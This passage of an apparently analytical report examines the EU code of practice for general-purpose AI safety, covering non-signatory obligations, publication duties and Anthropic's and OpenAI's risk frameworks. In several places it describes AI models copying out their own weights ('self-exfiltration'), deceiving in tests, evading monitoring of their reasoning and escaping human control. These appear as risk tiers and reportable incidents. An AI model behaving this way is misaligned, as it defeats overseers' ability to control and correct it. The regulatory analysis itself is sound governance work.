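A signatory can use its existing voluntary safety policy as its Framework and remain fully within the Code. The document can have any title but must have the contents that Measure 1.1 requires. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, contributed to the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. Its *GPAI Code of Practice* describes the Framework and the Model Report as formalising existing industry practice, and gives the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples.

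The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also allows a signatory to replace a particular security measure. Under Measure 6.2, a company that departs from one of the listed protections must put another in place that achieves the same objective. One objective is protection against insiders. If a listed measure does not suit a company's infrastructure, the company could, for example, arrange its systems so that no employee acting alone can copy the model's weights. Recital (f) is broader and concerns providers that can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by alternative means.

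Neither provision allows a signatory to drop the Framework. Measure 6.2 covers only security, and a recital helps readers interpret the commitments but does not cancel any of them.

In Article 55(2), "alternative" means proving compliance entirely outside the Code. A company that does this has to explain how it meets the requirements of Article 55 directly, but it does not have to give the AI Office a Framework or a Model Report, or define risk tiers. A company can make this choice separately for each chapter of the Code, and it loses the Code's benefits only for the chapters it leaves out.

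Whether a company has signed the safety chapter matters when its safety policy lacks something the chapter requires, such as a forecast of when its models will reach the next level of risk. A signatory that omits the forecast has failed to follow Measure 1.1, and it cannot fix this by calling the policy an alternative. A company that has not signed breaks no rule by omitting it, though the AI Office may well ask how the company prepares for more capable models.

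### What a company outside the Code must do

In its guidelines, the European Commission states that a provider outside the Code will have to tell the AI Office what measures it has implemented. It also expects the provider to explain how those measures ensure compliance with the Act, "for instance" by a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. The European Commission (2025) repeated both points in its answers to questions about signing the Code.

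The AI Office may also send providers outside the Code more requests for information and for access to their models for testing. It can make these requests at any point in a model's lifecycle, and they can cover any changes to the model. The Commission's explanation is that the AI Office will understand less about how these providers comply and will typically need more detail. The AI Office has the same powers over signatories but is likely to use them less often and less extensively.

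Providers that refuse to sign the Code face the same reporting expectations as those that sign. The AI Office wants all providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively, whether under the Code or as part of their alternative means. It also interprets the duty to report serious incidents broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model's parameters or "self-exfiltration", in which the model itself copies them out. The Act's confidentiality rules protect whatever a provider hands over under Article 55, including trade secrets.

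The Commission does not prescribe a layout for a gap analysis. The table below shows one possible form, with four rows for an invented company:

| What the Code requires | What the company does | The difference | How the company argues that it meets Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers for all four specified risks (Measure 4.1) | Has tiers for three of them; for harmful manipulation, an expert panel reviews each model before release | No tier for manipulation | The panel assesses the risk and can demand safeguards or block the release |
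| A report within two days if the model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure (Commitment 9) | Reports within five days | Three days slower | The Act requires a report "without undue delay" and sets no number of days |
| Clear responsibilities for managing risk, for instance with a separate executive who checks the risk management (Measure 8.1) | The head of research does the checking; an outside auditor reviews every release decision | No separate executive | The auditor provides the independent check |
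| Independent outside evaluation, with exceptions (Appendix 3) | An outside laboratory tests every new model | Stricter than the Code | The tests go beyond what the Code accepts as a way to meet the duty to evaluate |

The last column matters most because the legal test is Article 55, not the Code. A company that listed only its differences from the Code would show the AI Office where to look for problems but give it no reason to think the company complies with Article 55.

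The outside laboratory is the company's strongest point. The company uses neither of the exceptions that ALLAI criticised in the Code, which let signatories skip independent evaluation when they declare a model "similarly safe" to one already on the market or when they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

The company's way of assigning responsibility could also pass, since Article 55 does not mention executives and the Code itself permits other structures. To prepare this row, the company could work through the European Commission's October 2026 checklist for Measure 8.1. It would need to show that the auditor sees the test results in time to affect the decision, because an auditor who only reviews the paperwork afterwards can do little to constrain the head of research.

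The case for taking five days to report an incident is weak. The Act requires reporting "without undue delay" and does not set a number of days, but a company can send a short first notice about a power cut while it is still investigating the cause. The Code's two-day limit suggests that experts considered this feasible. To defend the longer period, the company would have to explain what it needs to do in the extra three days before it can send the notice.

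The expert panel is the hardest alternative to judge. Article 55 requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a panel can do both. But if the panel has no criteria, the company cannot show that it would treat two equally dangerous models alike or resist commercial pressure. The company could address this by writing down what would make the panel block a release, which would give it something close to a risk tier, although perhaps not a measurable one.

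A company that has not signed the Code still has to study it closely to make this kind of comparison. CSET described the Code as a useful signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from providers who take different measures. The company will probably also write a document that resembles a Framework, because it is difficult to explain how it manages risk without describing how it assesses risks and when it would hold a model back. It has more freedom over the contents than a signatory, but it may have just as much to write.

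### What signing gives a company

Signing the Code changes how the Commission supervises a company, but not the company's legal duties. If a company adheres to the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on monitoring that adherence, so the company knows in advance what the AI Office will mainly check and can organise its records around the Code's measures.

If a signatory breaks the Act, the Commission may, depending on the circumstances, treat the commitments the signatory has implemented as a mitigating factor when setting the fine. The maximum fine is the same for signatories and non-signatories. Signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Its members can discuss how to interpret vague terms such as "appropriate" before a dispute arises.

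The European Commission also gave signatories leeway during the first year, promising not to fault them for violating the Act if they had not fully implemented every commitment immediately after signing. It recognised that some measures, such as those for cybersecurity, take time to build. This leeway ended on 2 August 2026.

Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act, because the Code grants no presumption of conformity. The Commission could in principle find that a company had followed the Code and still breached Article 55. This seems unlikely, because the Commission has judged the Code adequate, and a company that had followed it in good faith, rather than merely signed it, would have a strong defence.

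The opposite case, in which a signatory misses one of the Code's measures, is more likely to arise. A company might, for instance, review its Framework two months late. The Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations", so this is not automatically a breach of the Act. But the company can no longer cite the Code as evidence on that matter and must show in some other way that it manages the risk properly.

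A company can withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version, so signing in 2025 did not commit a company to later versions.

### Who has chosen what

The Commission announced some 26 first signatories at the start of August 2025 (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Euronews). An older copy of the Commission's list has 28 full signatories, and by September 2026 the list had 21. Eight of the 28 had gone, among them Lawise, Humane Technology and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The list contains no explanation of the departures. All the large AI developers that had signed were still on it.

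Since many of the 21 probably don't need a Framework, the positions of the best-known developers are more informative than the total:

| Developer | Safety and security | Transparency and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | The Code | The Code |
| xAI | The Code | Alternative means |
| Meta | Alternative means | Alternative means |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Alternative means, for any model the duties cover | Alternative means, for any model the duties cover |

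Of the developers that have not signed the whole Code, only xAI still needs a Framework. It signed just the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same commitments on systemic risk as OpenAI or Google. According to the Commission, it must show that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations through alternative adequate means. Meta, which people sometimes group with xAI as having rejected the Code, has not made the systemic risk commitments.

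No major Chinese developer is on the list of signatories, and none is required to be. The list doesn't show whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI has reported alternative measures to the AI Office. Like any other provider, they must comply with Article 55 if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

All three have released models whose weights anyone can download, but this does not exempt them. The Act relieves providers of some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, but the Commission's guidelines confirm that this relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a European company that modifies a model with systemic risk so much that it becomes the provider of the modified version must notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models itself. It would then have to choose between the Code and alternative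 means, even if the original developer had never dealt with the AI Office.

### Meta's refusal

Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Euronews, it said in July 2025 that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

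There is a good case for the complaint about scope. Article 55 states its four duties in a few lines. The Code turns them into ten commitments, with risk tiers, safety margins, forecasts and a recommended division of work among executives, none of which the Article mentions. ALLAI also thinks the Code goes beyond the Act's objectives, because it introduces tiers of "acceptable" systemic risk. But unlike Meta, which wanted a lighter Code, ALLAI would presumably want a stricter one, because it considers every systemic risk unacceptable and objects to letting companies decide otherwise.

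Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is easier to defend now than when the company made it. A signatory takes on all these commitments and still gets no presumption of conformity, as the legislators confirmed in 2026. The Code also affects companies that refuse to sign, because the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's. On this view, a voluntary text by independent experts has become the standard for everyone, although no parliament voted on it.

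Google shared Meta's concern about innovation, although it signed the Code. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, warned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". CSET welcomed the safety chapter but judged that it went far beyond current industry practice, which suggests that complying is a real burden.

The European Commission generally answers complaints about scope by saying that the Code creates no new duties and extends no existing ones. This is legally correct, but it does not address the Code's role as a point of comparison for companies that refuse to sign it. A better reply is that under Article 56, codes are meant to cover risk-management procedures, so the legislators clearly expected a code to be more detailed than Article 55. Some of that detail also follows from the duty to mitigate risk, since a company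 can hardly do this sensibly without deciding how much risk is too much. Other details, such as which executive checks the risk management, are harder to derive from the Act, and a company can most easily replace these through alternative means.

Legal uncertainty is a weak reason to refuse to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign has no definition of "adequate", no agreed format and no date by which it will know whether its approach is adequate. It also gives up the possible reduction in fines. A signatory at least has a text that the Commission has declared adequate, and it can leave if the text changes for the worse.

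There is little evidence on either side about how the Code affects innovation. Google signed despite its reservations, so it evidently did not find the cost prohibitive. ALLAI expects the Code to give signatories a competitive advantage by increasing consumers' trust, but it offers no data. Meta must comply with Article 55 whether or not it signs, so refusing saves it only the cost that the Code would have added.

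Measure 4.2 may require a company to withdraw or recall a model, but developers that publish their weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. Refusing the Code does not remove this problem, because the Commission can order a recall under the Act itself.

Refusing to sign the Code makes most sense for a company that manages severe risks very differently from how the Code does and can document that its approach works. A company that refuses in the hope of doing less is likely to be disappointed, because it has to justify each of its measures to a regulator that can compare them with the Code.

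## What must be published and what developers have published

A signatory of the Code must show the AI Office its whole Framework. It has to publish at most a summary, and some signatories do not have to publish one.

### What the AI Office receives

Under Measure 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its Framework, and to every update, within five business days of confirming it. In the earlier example of a model due for release on 1 March 2027, the company had to confirm its Framework by 8 February, so it would have to give the AI Office access by 15 February.

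A company must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, so the AI Office should normally have at least a week to read it before the release. The company does not have to wait for approval. The company can submit its Model Report as late as the release date, or up to 15 business days afterwards, so the AI Office will often know the company's limits before it learns how the new model compares with them.

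Measure 1.4 has no exception for sensitive material in a Framework, whereas Measure 7.7 allows redactions to a Model Report if national security law requires them. A plausible reason is that a Model Report can contain classified test results, for example about nuclear weapons, while a Framework mostly describes thresholds and procedures.

The AI Office can also ask for material that appears in neither document. Under Measure 10.1, the company must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, and of how the model fits into larger AI systems. It must keep these for at least ten years after release. It must also keep track of its key decisions about risk, although it can wait for a request before compiling them.

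Under the Act's confidentiality rules, the AI Office cannot freely publish a Framework that a company has kept private, so outsiders depend largely on what the company releases.

### What the public receives

Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make its safeguards less effective. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the safeguards and of the results of the risk assessment. The Code sets no such minimum for the summary of a Framework, so a signatory could mention its risk tiers without publishing their thresholds.

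The condition is hard to apply because the Code does not define "necessary" or specify who decides. For example, a company's threshold for biological risk might depend on a test that outside virologists know to be flawed, but they could not point this out unless the company published the threshold. On a broad reading, publication is necessary whenever outsiders could help find such mistakes, which is nearly always. The company could answer that the AI Office has the whole Framework and can consult virologists itself, so publication would be useful but not necessary.

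The broad reading fits better with the purpose-based interpretation that the chapter's recitals call for. But the company first decides for itself whether publication is necessary, and the Code sets no deadline for publishing. Someone who finds no Framework on a signatory's website therefore cannot tell whether the company has neglected a duty, has judged publication unnecessary or has no model with systemic risk.

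### The exemption for similar or safer models

Even where the public would otherwise get a summary, the Code makes an exception for models that add little risk to what is already on the market. The company has to compare its model with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions in Appendix 2.1:

- It came onto the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
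- The company knows enough about its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others if the company has all the information it would need to assess them, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, and the company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could make the new model materially more dangerous. The company can disregard a small increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk. Because benchmarks are imprecise, the comparison needs a sufficiently wide safety margin.

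Suppose a company releases a large model after a full assessment, then releases a cheaper model six months later. The large model scored 60% on a test of hacking skills and the cheaper one scored 52%. If the other benchmarks show the same pattern and the safeguards are equally strong, the company doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for the cheaper model. If the cheaper model had scored 66%, the company would have to argue that the extra six points made no material difference to the risk.

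The exemption for the Framework is narrower, because *all* of the company's models must be similarly safe or safer. If the large model was more capable than anything the company could compare it with, the company cannot use this exemption, however many cheap models it releases later. A developer that keeps releasing more capable models will therefore rarely qualify. Even an exempt company must give the AI Office its unredacted Framework, since the exemption in Measure 10.2 applies only to publication.

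The rule about older models helps a company that already had a strong model in mid-2025 more than it helps a newcomer with an equally capable one. OpenAI's o3 was on the market before July 2025, so OpenAI could use it as a reference model even though it never went through the Code's assessment. A competitor such as Mistral AI normally could not, because it lacks the necessary information about o3.

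Similarity is also specific to each risk. A model might be no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking. Measure 10.2 does not specify whether such a model qualifies, but the chapter's exemption from six-monthly Model Report updates requires similarity for every identified risk. It makes sense to read Measure 10.2 the same way, since otherwise a company could cite a model's biology scores to avoid publishing anything about it, even if its hacking abilities made it much more dangerous.

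If a reference model loses its status, for instance because users discover a dangerous ability that the tests missed, the company has six months to find another. If it can't, it must apply the whole chapter to the newer model, including any parts of the assessment it skipped.

### The documents on the public record

Large developers publish more than Measure 10.2 requires. Several had public policies before the Code existed, and California has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit. By September 2026, seven of them had issued more than one labelled version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

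| Developer | Document | Latest version | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Fourth version, July 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
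| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 2026 | In version 3.0: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (2025 title) | 2026 | In 2025: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | First version, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
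| xAI | Risk Management Framework (2025 title) | June 2026 | In August 2025: malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (2025 title) | 2, 2026 | In version 1.1: cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |

Mistral AI has signed the Code, but it is not among the developers whose revisions Zhu traced, and it is unclear whether it has a public framework.

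Two people could cite the same version of a framework and be reading different commitments. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with a changed one at the same web address or under the same version label. Two of the nine replacements made material changes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. In 2025, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment, and models that replicate and adapt on their own. A minority of frameworks cover other harms, such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

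The clearest gap between these documents and the Code is harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks. Microsoft and Amazon did not list it among the main risks in their 2025 documents, so each would have to add it to its policy or cover it in another document.

It is often hard to tell which of these documents, if any, a company uses as its Framework. The Code does not require a company to name the document publicly, and the AI Office may hold a longer version. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares five companies' policies with the Code's measures on decisions and responsibilities, and its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) does the same for the risks they cover. These comparisons help readers see where a policy matches the Code, but the institute selected the documents, and the companies may not have submitted them to the AI Office.

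The same two comparisons, from November 2025, also include the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, but list no framework for any of them. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, did publish a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The Code's rules on publication do not bind companies that haven't signed it, and Article 55 does not require a public document, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could in principle satisfy the AI Office without publishing anything.

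### One document or two

A company that must give the AI Office a Framework and also wants a public safety policy can write one document for both purposes. Readers then have a single text to check, and the company cannot easily promise the public one thing and the regulator another. The drawback is that the regulator can use every promise in the policy against the company. If the company commits to an ambitious measure and fails to carry it out, it has to record the failure in its next Framework assessment, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving the measure out.

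Alternatively, the company can put what the law requires into a compliance document and keep its voluntary policy separate. It can then set ambitious goals in the policy at less legal risk, and a new law does not force it to rewrite the policy. But it can loosen the policy without changing the compliance document, and outsiders have to read both documents to learn what it has promised.

Anthropic has chosen to have two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025. Adapting the existing policy would have been an obvious choice, because Anthropic wrote in July 2025, when it announced that it intended to sign the Code, that the Code's Frameworks "build upon" that policy.

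### Anthropic's compliance document

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the new document thirteen days before the Californian law took effect. The document describes how the company assesses and mitigates the risks it covers, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, and it includes a tiered system for evaluating what models can do. According to the announcement, the document serves as the compliance framework for the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements".

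Anthropic (2026) was more specific in a February post about its voluntary policy. It listed the EU's codes of practice alongside California and New York laws that require frameworks for severe risks, and said it addresses these requirements through public documentation "including" the Frontier Compliance Framework. This is the clearest public link between the document and the Code, but Anthropic may also have given the AI Office a fuller version or other documents.

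The list of risks now also matches the Code. In December 2025, Anthropic named cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description of the document, so the description covers all four systemic risks that the Code specifies. The European rules are a likely reason for the addition, since the Californian law does not single out manipulation.

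In the compliance document, Anthropic also commits to publishing a changelog, with its reasons, within 30 days of any material update. Zhu found that the changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from the portal where it publishes the document, so readers can't check the changes it describes against the old versions.

### Anthropic's voluntary policy

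In the first two versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's commitments to stricter safeguards applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's own plans are firmer for some risks than for others. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company says it will keep its present safeguards, which include filters, access controls for trusted users and protection of the model weights, or replace them with equally strong ones. It also plans measures for models that could automate AI research, such as complete logs of critical development work, but says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

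Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company analyses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic can change a safeguard it has described in a report, but it must disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

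Two other parts of the policy are even weaker. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan for improving its safeguards, as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It also says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not, but it promises to delay a model to meet them in some circumstances, for example if it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

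Anthropic justifies this caution by arguing that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The policy therefore allows the company to consider "marginal risk", the danger its models add to what other companies' models already cause. If an argument based on marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

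### Why one document would not have been enough

Anthropic says the separation keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important, instead of expanding it "to address every obligation we face". It uses separate documents where the law requires more than the policy covers, or something different. In the policy, "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning, while some laws define the term with specific thresholds.

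The voluntary policy's contents support this explanation, since it has no threshold for cyber offence, radiological or nuclear weapons, or harmful manipulation. Yet in April 2026, the Commission was discussing Anthropic's models with the company, including cyber models not yet available in the EU. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who pointed to Anthropic's commitment to the Code and the resulting duty to assess and mitigate risks.

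The conflict over thresholds is deeper. After two and a half years of using capability levels set in advance, Anthropic concluded that they were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

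Anthropic therefore says in its current policy that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which tests it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The Code requires companies to define measurable tiers before they are needed. A company that thinks such tiers are a poor guide can still set them because it has agreed to, but it is awkward to set them and criticize them in the same document.

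The argument about competitors would also be difficult to defend in a Framework, because what Measure 4.2 requires depends on the risks from the company's own model. A rival's plan to release something equally dangerous soon may be a reason to go ahead, but it does not reduce those risks.

The separation has good reasons, but it makes Anthropic's commitments harder to track. When the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, it moved commitments on security audits into a compliance document. According to Zhu, Anthropic's account of the revision did not connect the two. Someone who read only the new policy would conclude that Anthropic had dropped the commitments, and nothing in the compliance document shows that they were once part of the voluntary policy.

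### How much should be public

Companies have real reasons to keep parts of these documents private. Anthropic lists four for its Risk Reports: legal duties (such as export controls), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Public safety is the strongest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including a section on the limitations of that monitoring. A reviewer needs to know about these gaps to judge the risk, but the same information would help an employee who wanted to steal a model.

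These reasons apply less to a Framework. Knowing the test score at which a company tightens its safeguards does not help anyone get past them, and competitors gain little from knowing which executive oversees risk. Some other contents are more sensitive. A forecast of when the company will pass its next tier gives clues about its plans for new models, and trigger points based on training compute might do the same. A company could remove these, along with details of how it protects its weights, and still publish most of the document.

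Fuller publication would let more people find mistakes. The AI Office has limited staff and may not have a specialist for every test a company relies on. Outside researchers could also compare companies, which confidentiality rules make hard for anyone except the regulator. And a company that relaxes a limit it has published does some harm to its reputation.

That last benefit depends on people noticing the change. To test how easy this is, Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks, commitment by commitment, with the developers' own accounts of what they had changed. The sample included eight revisions with such an account and 392 material changes. Developers did not mention 30% of these changes in their accounts. For another 34%, they named the commitment or the general kind of commitment, but did not say what had changed or in which direction.

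Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. By Zhu's count, developers failed to properly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined a threshold for AI research partly by giving an example, a doubling of the rate of progress in 2020–2024. In one revision it removed the figure and the dates, while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

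These figures are approximate. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed much better on whether it had pointed to the change at all, so the 30% figure is more dependable than the combined 64%. Zhu does not infer that the companies meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may describe the changes they care about most.

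The changelog that the Code requires only partly solves this problem, because an entry such as "we made our safeguards less prescriptive" could satisfy the requirement without identifying which commitments changed. The AI Office can compare the unredacted versions, but the public can compare versions only if the company publishes both and keeps the old one available.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. They could also publish a redline, a copy of the document with the edits marked. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its voluntary policy, but not for its largest, the rewrite of February 2026. A redline shows every edit but not which ones matter, so the list would be more useful to most readers.

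Neither would reveal secrets if the text is already public. The same is true of old versions, because anyone could have copied them while they were online. Anthropic's removal of three versions of its compliance document is therefore hard to justify on grounds of security or confidentiality.

A company that has to keep something private can let outsiders check whether the redactions are reasonable. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report and aims to give a brief reason. If the report covers a model that could automate AI research, and the redactions prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see almost the entire text and publish an assessment. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can say publicly whether the redactions were justified.

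Anthropic has also restricted access inside the company. All staff with regular clearance used to receive the fully unredacted report. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share it with at least 200 employees, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some information is important to the assessment but too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows. This may be sensible security, but it also means fewer employees could notice that a public report leaves out something important.

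The Code has no equivalent of the outside reviewer for redactions. Under Measure 10.2, the company writes the summary and decides what to remove, and only the AI Office can compare the result with the original. The AI Office could ask a company why it removed a threshold. Thresholds rarely help attackers, so the company should usually have to publish them.

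## OpenAI's published framework compared with the Code

OpenAI has identified its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 20-page document dated 28 May 2026, as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. Outsiders can therefore check it against the Code's list of what such a framework should contain. The document is also the framework that OpenAI must publish under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

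The AI Office receives the full Framework, which may contain items missing from the public summary, so a missing item does not prove that OpenAI has broken a commitment. OpenAI's statements about its own practice are stronger evidence than omissions. For example, if OpenAI writes that it is still working out how to assess a risk, the full version is unlikely to contain a finished method.

The May text appears to be the latest version. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) still presented it as current at the end of July. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) noted an edit on 10 September but no substantive change. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, monitors OpenAI's web page about the framework but not the document itself.

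### Its relation to the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has kept its voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, alongside the new document. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Anthropic also has two documents, but OpenAI links its two more closely. It says that they describe its practices together, and it refers readers to an appendix of the older policy for details of how it decides on releases.

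The two documents define severe harm very differently. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In the newer Frontier Governance Framework, severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would meet only the newer definition.

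The lower figures appear to come from the Californian law, since the Code sets no number of deaths. They suit weapons and cyberattacks better than manipulation, because a stolen election might cause no deaths or property damage. But OpenAI's definition "includes" incidents above these figures rather than being limited to them, so it leaves room for other severe harms.

The Preparedness Framework tracks three areas most closely: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework covers all four of the Code's specified risks and divides some of them into three tiers, but OpenAI did not tie those tiers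 to similar limits on release or development.

The older policy also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. The Frontier Governance Framework omits this clause, which would be as hard to defend there as Anthropic's argument about competitors.

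In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the older policy. The company will probably have to revise the Frontier Governance Framework too, since it uses the policy's thresholds and relies on its appendix.

### The three tiers

In plain words, OpenAI defines its tiers as follows:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
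|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps about as much as public sources do, or gives real technical help with known methods of attack | Lets small organisations attack on a larger scale, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the search for useful vulnerabilities | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and builds working exploits without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
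| Chemical and biological weapons | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses connected equipment to make a biological one without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level; deceives only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to | Matches experts on long, complex tasks and reliably evades detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and hides so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control |

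For cyber offence and for chemical and biological weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the older policy's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI still measures "meaningful help" to a novice against the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach Tier 2 even if other AI models offer the same help. This fixed baseline is useful because, without it, each new model could look harmless next to the previous one.

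The tiers contain no test scores, although the Code requires tiers to be measurable. OpenAI says it runs automated evaluations with preset performance levels, and that a model which reaches one of these levels may have reached a new tier. It does not publish the levels, but this omission proves little, because OpenAI says they exist and the AI Office can ask for them. The levels alone do not determine a model's tier. OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment", which also takes into account evidence such as expert testing and the quality of the evaluations.

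OpenAI also describes a qualitative safety margin. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. This approach is cautious about capabilities, but OpenAI does not explain what allowance it makes for safeguards that fail.

The cyber tiers are out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the Astra model met the older policy's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Tier 3, the top cyber tier, has nearly the same wording, so Astra has presumably reached it too. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier above what the model has reached, so OpenAI needs a fourth. It may have added one to the full Framework. But it has promised to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update to the public document,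 and a new top tier would seem to require one.

The row for chemical and biological weapons covers only part of the corresponding risk in the Code, which also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's reasons for the omission resemble METR's. A nuclear bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, and much of the expertise is classified, so OpenAI says it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It promises further research and talks with national security authorities. OpenAI's argument explains why it has no public test for nuclear weapons, but the Code makes no exception for risks that are hard to study.

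### Why the loss-of-control tiers are weaker

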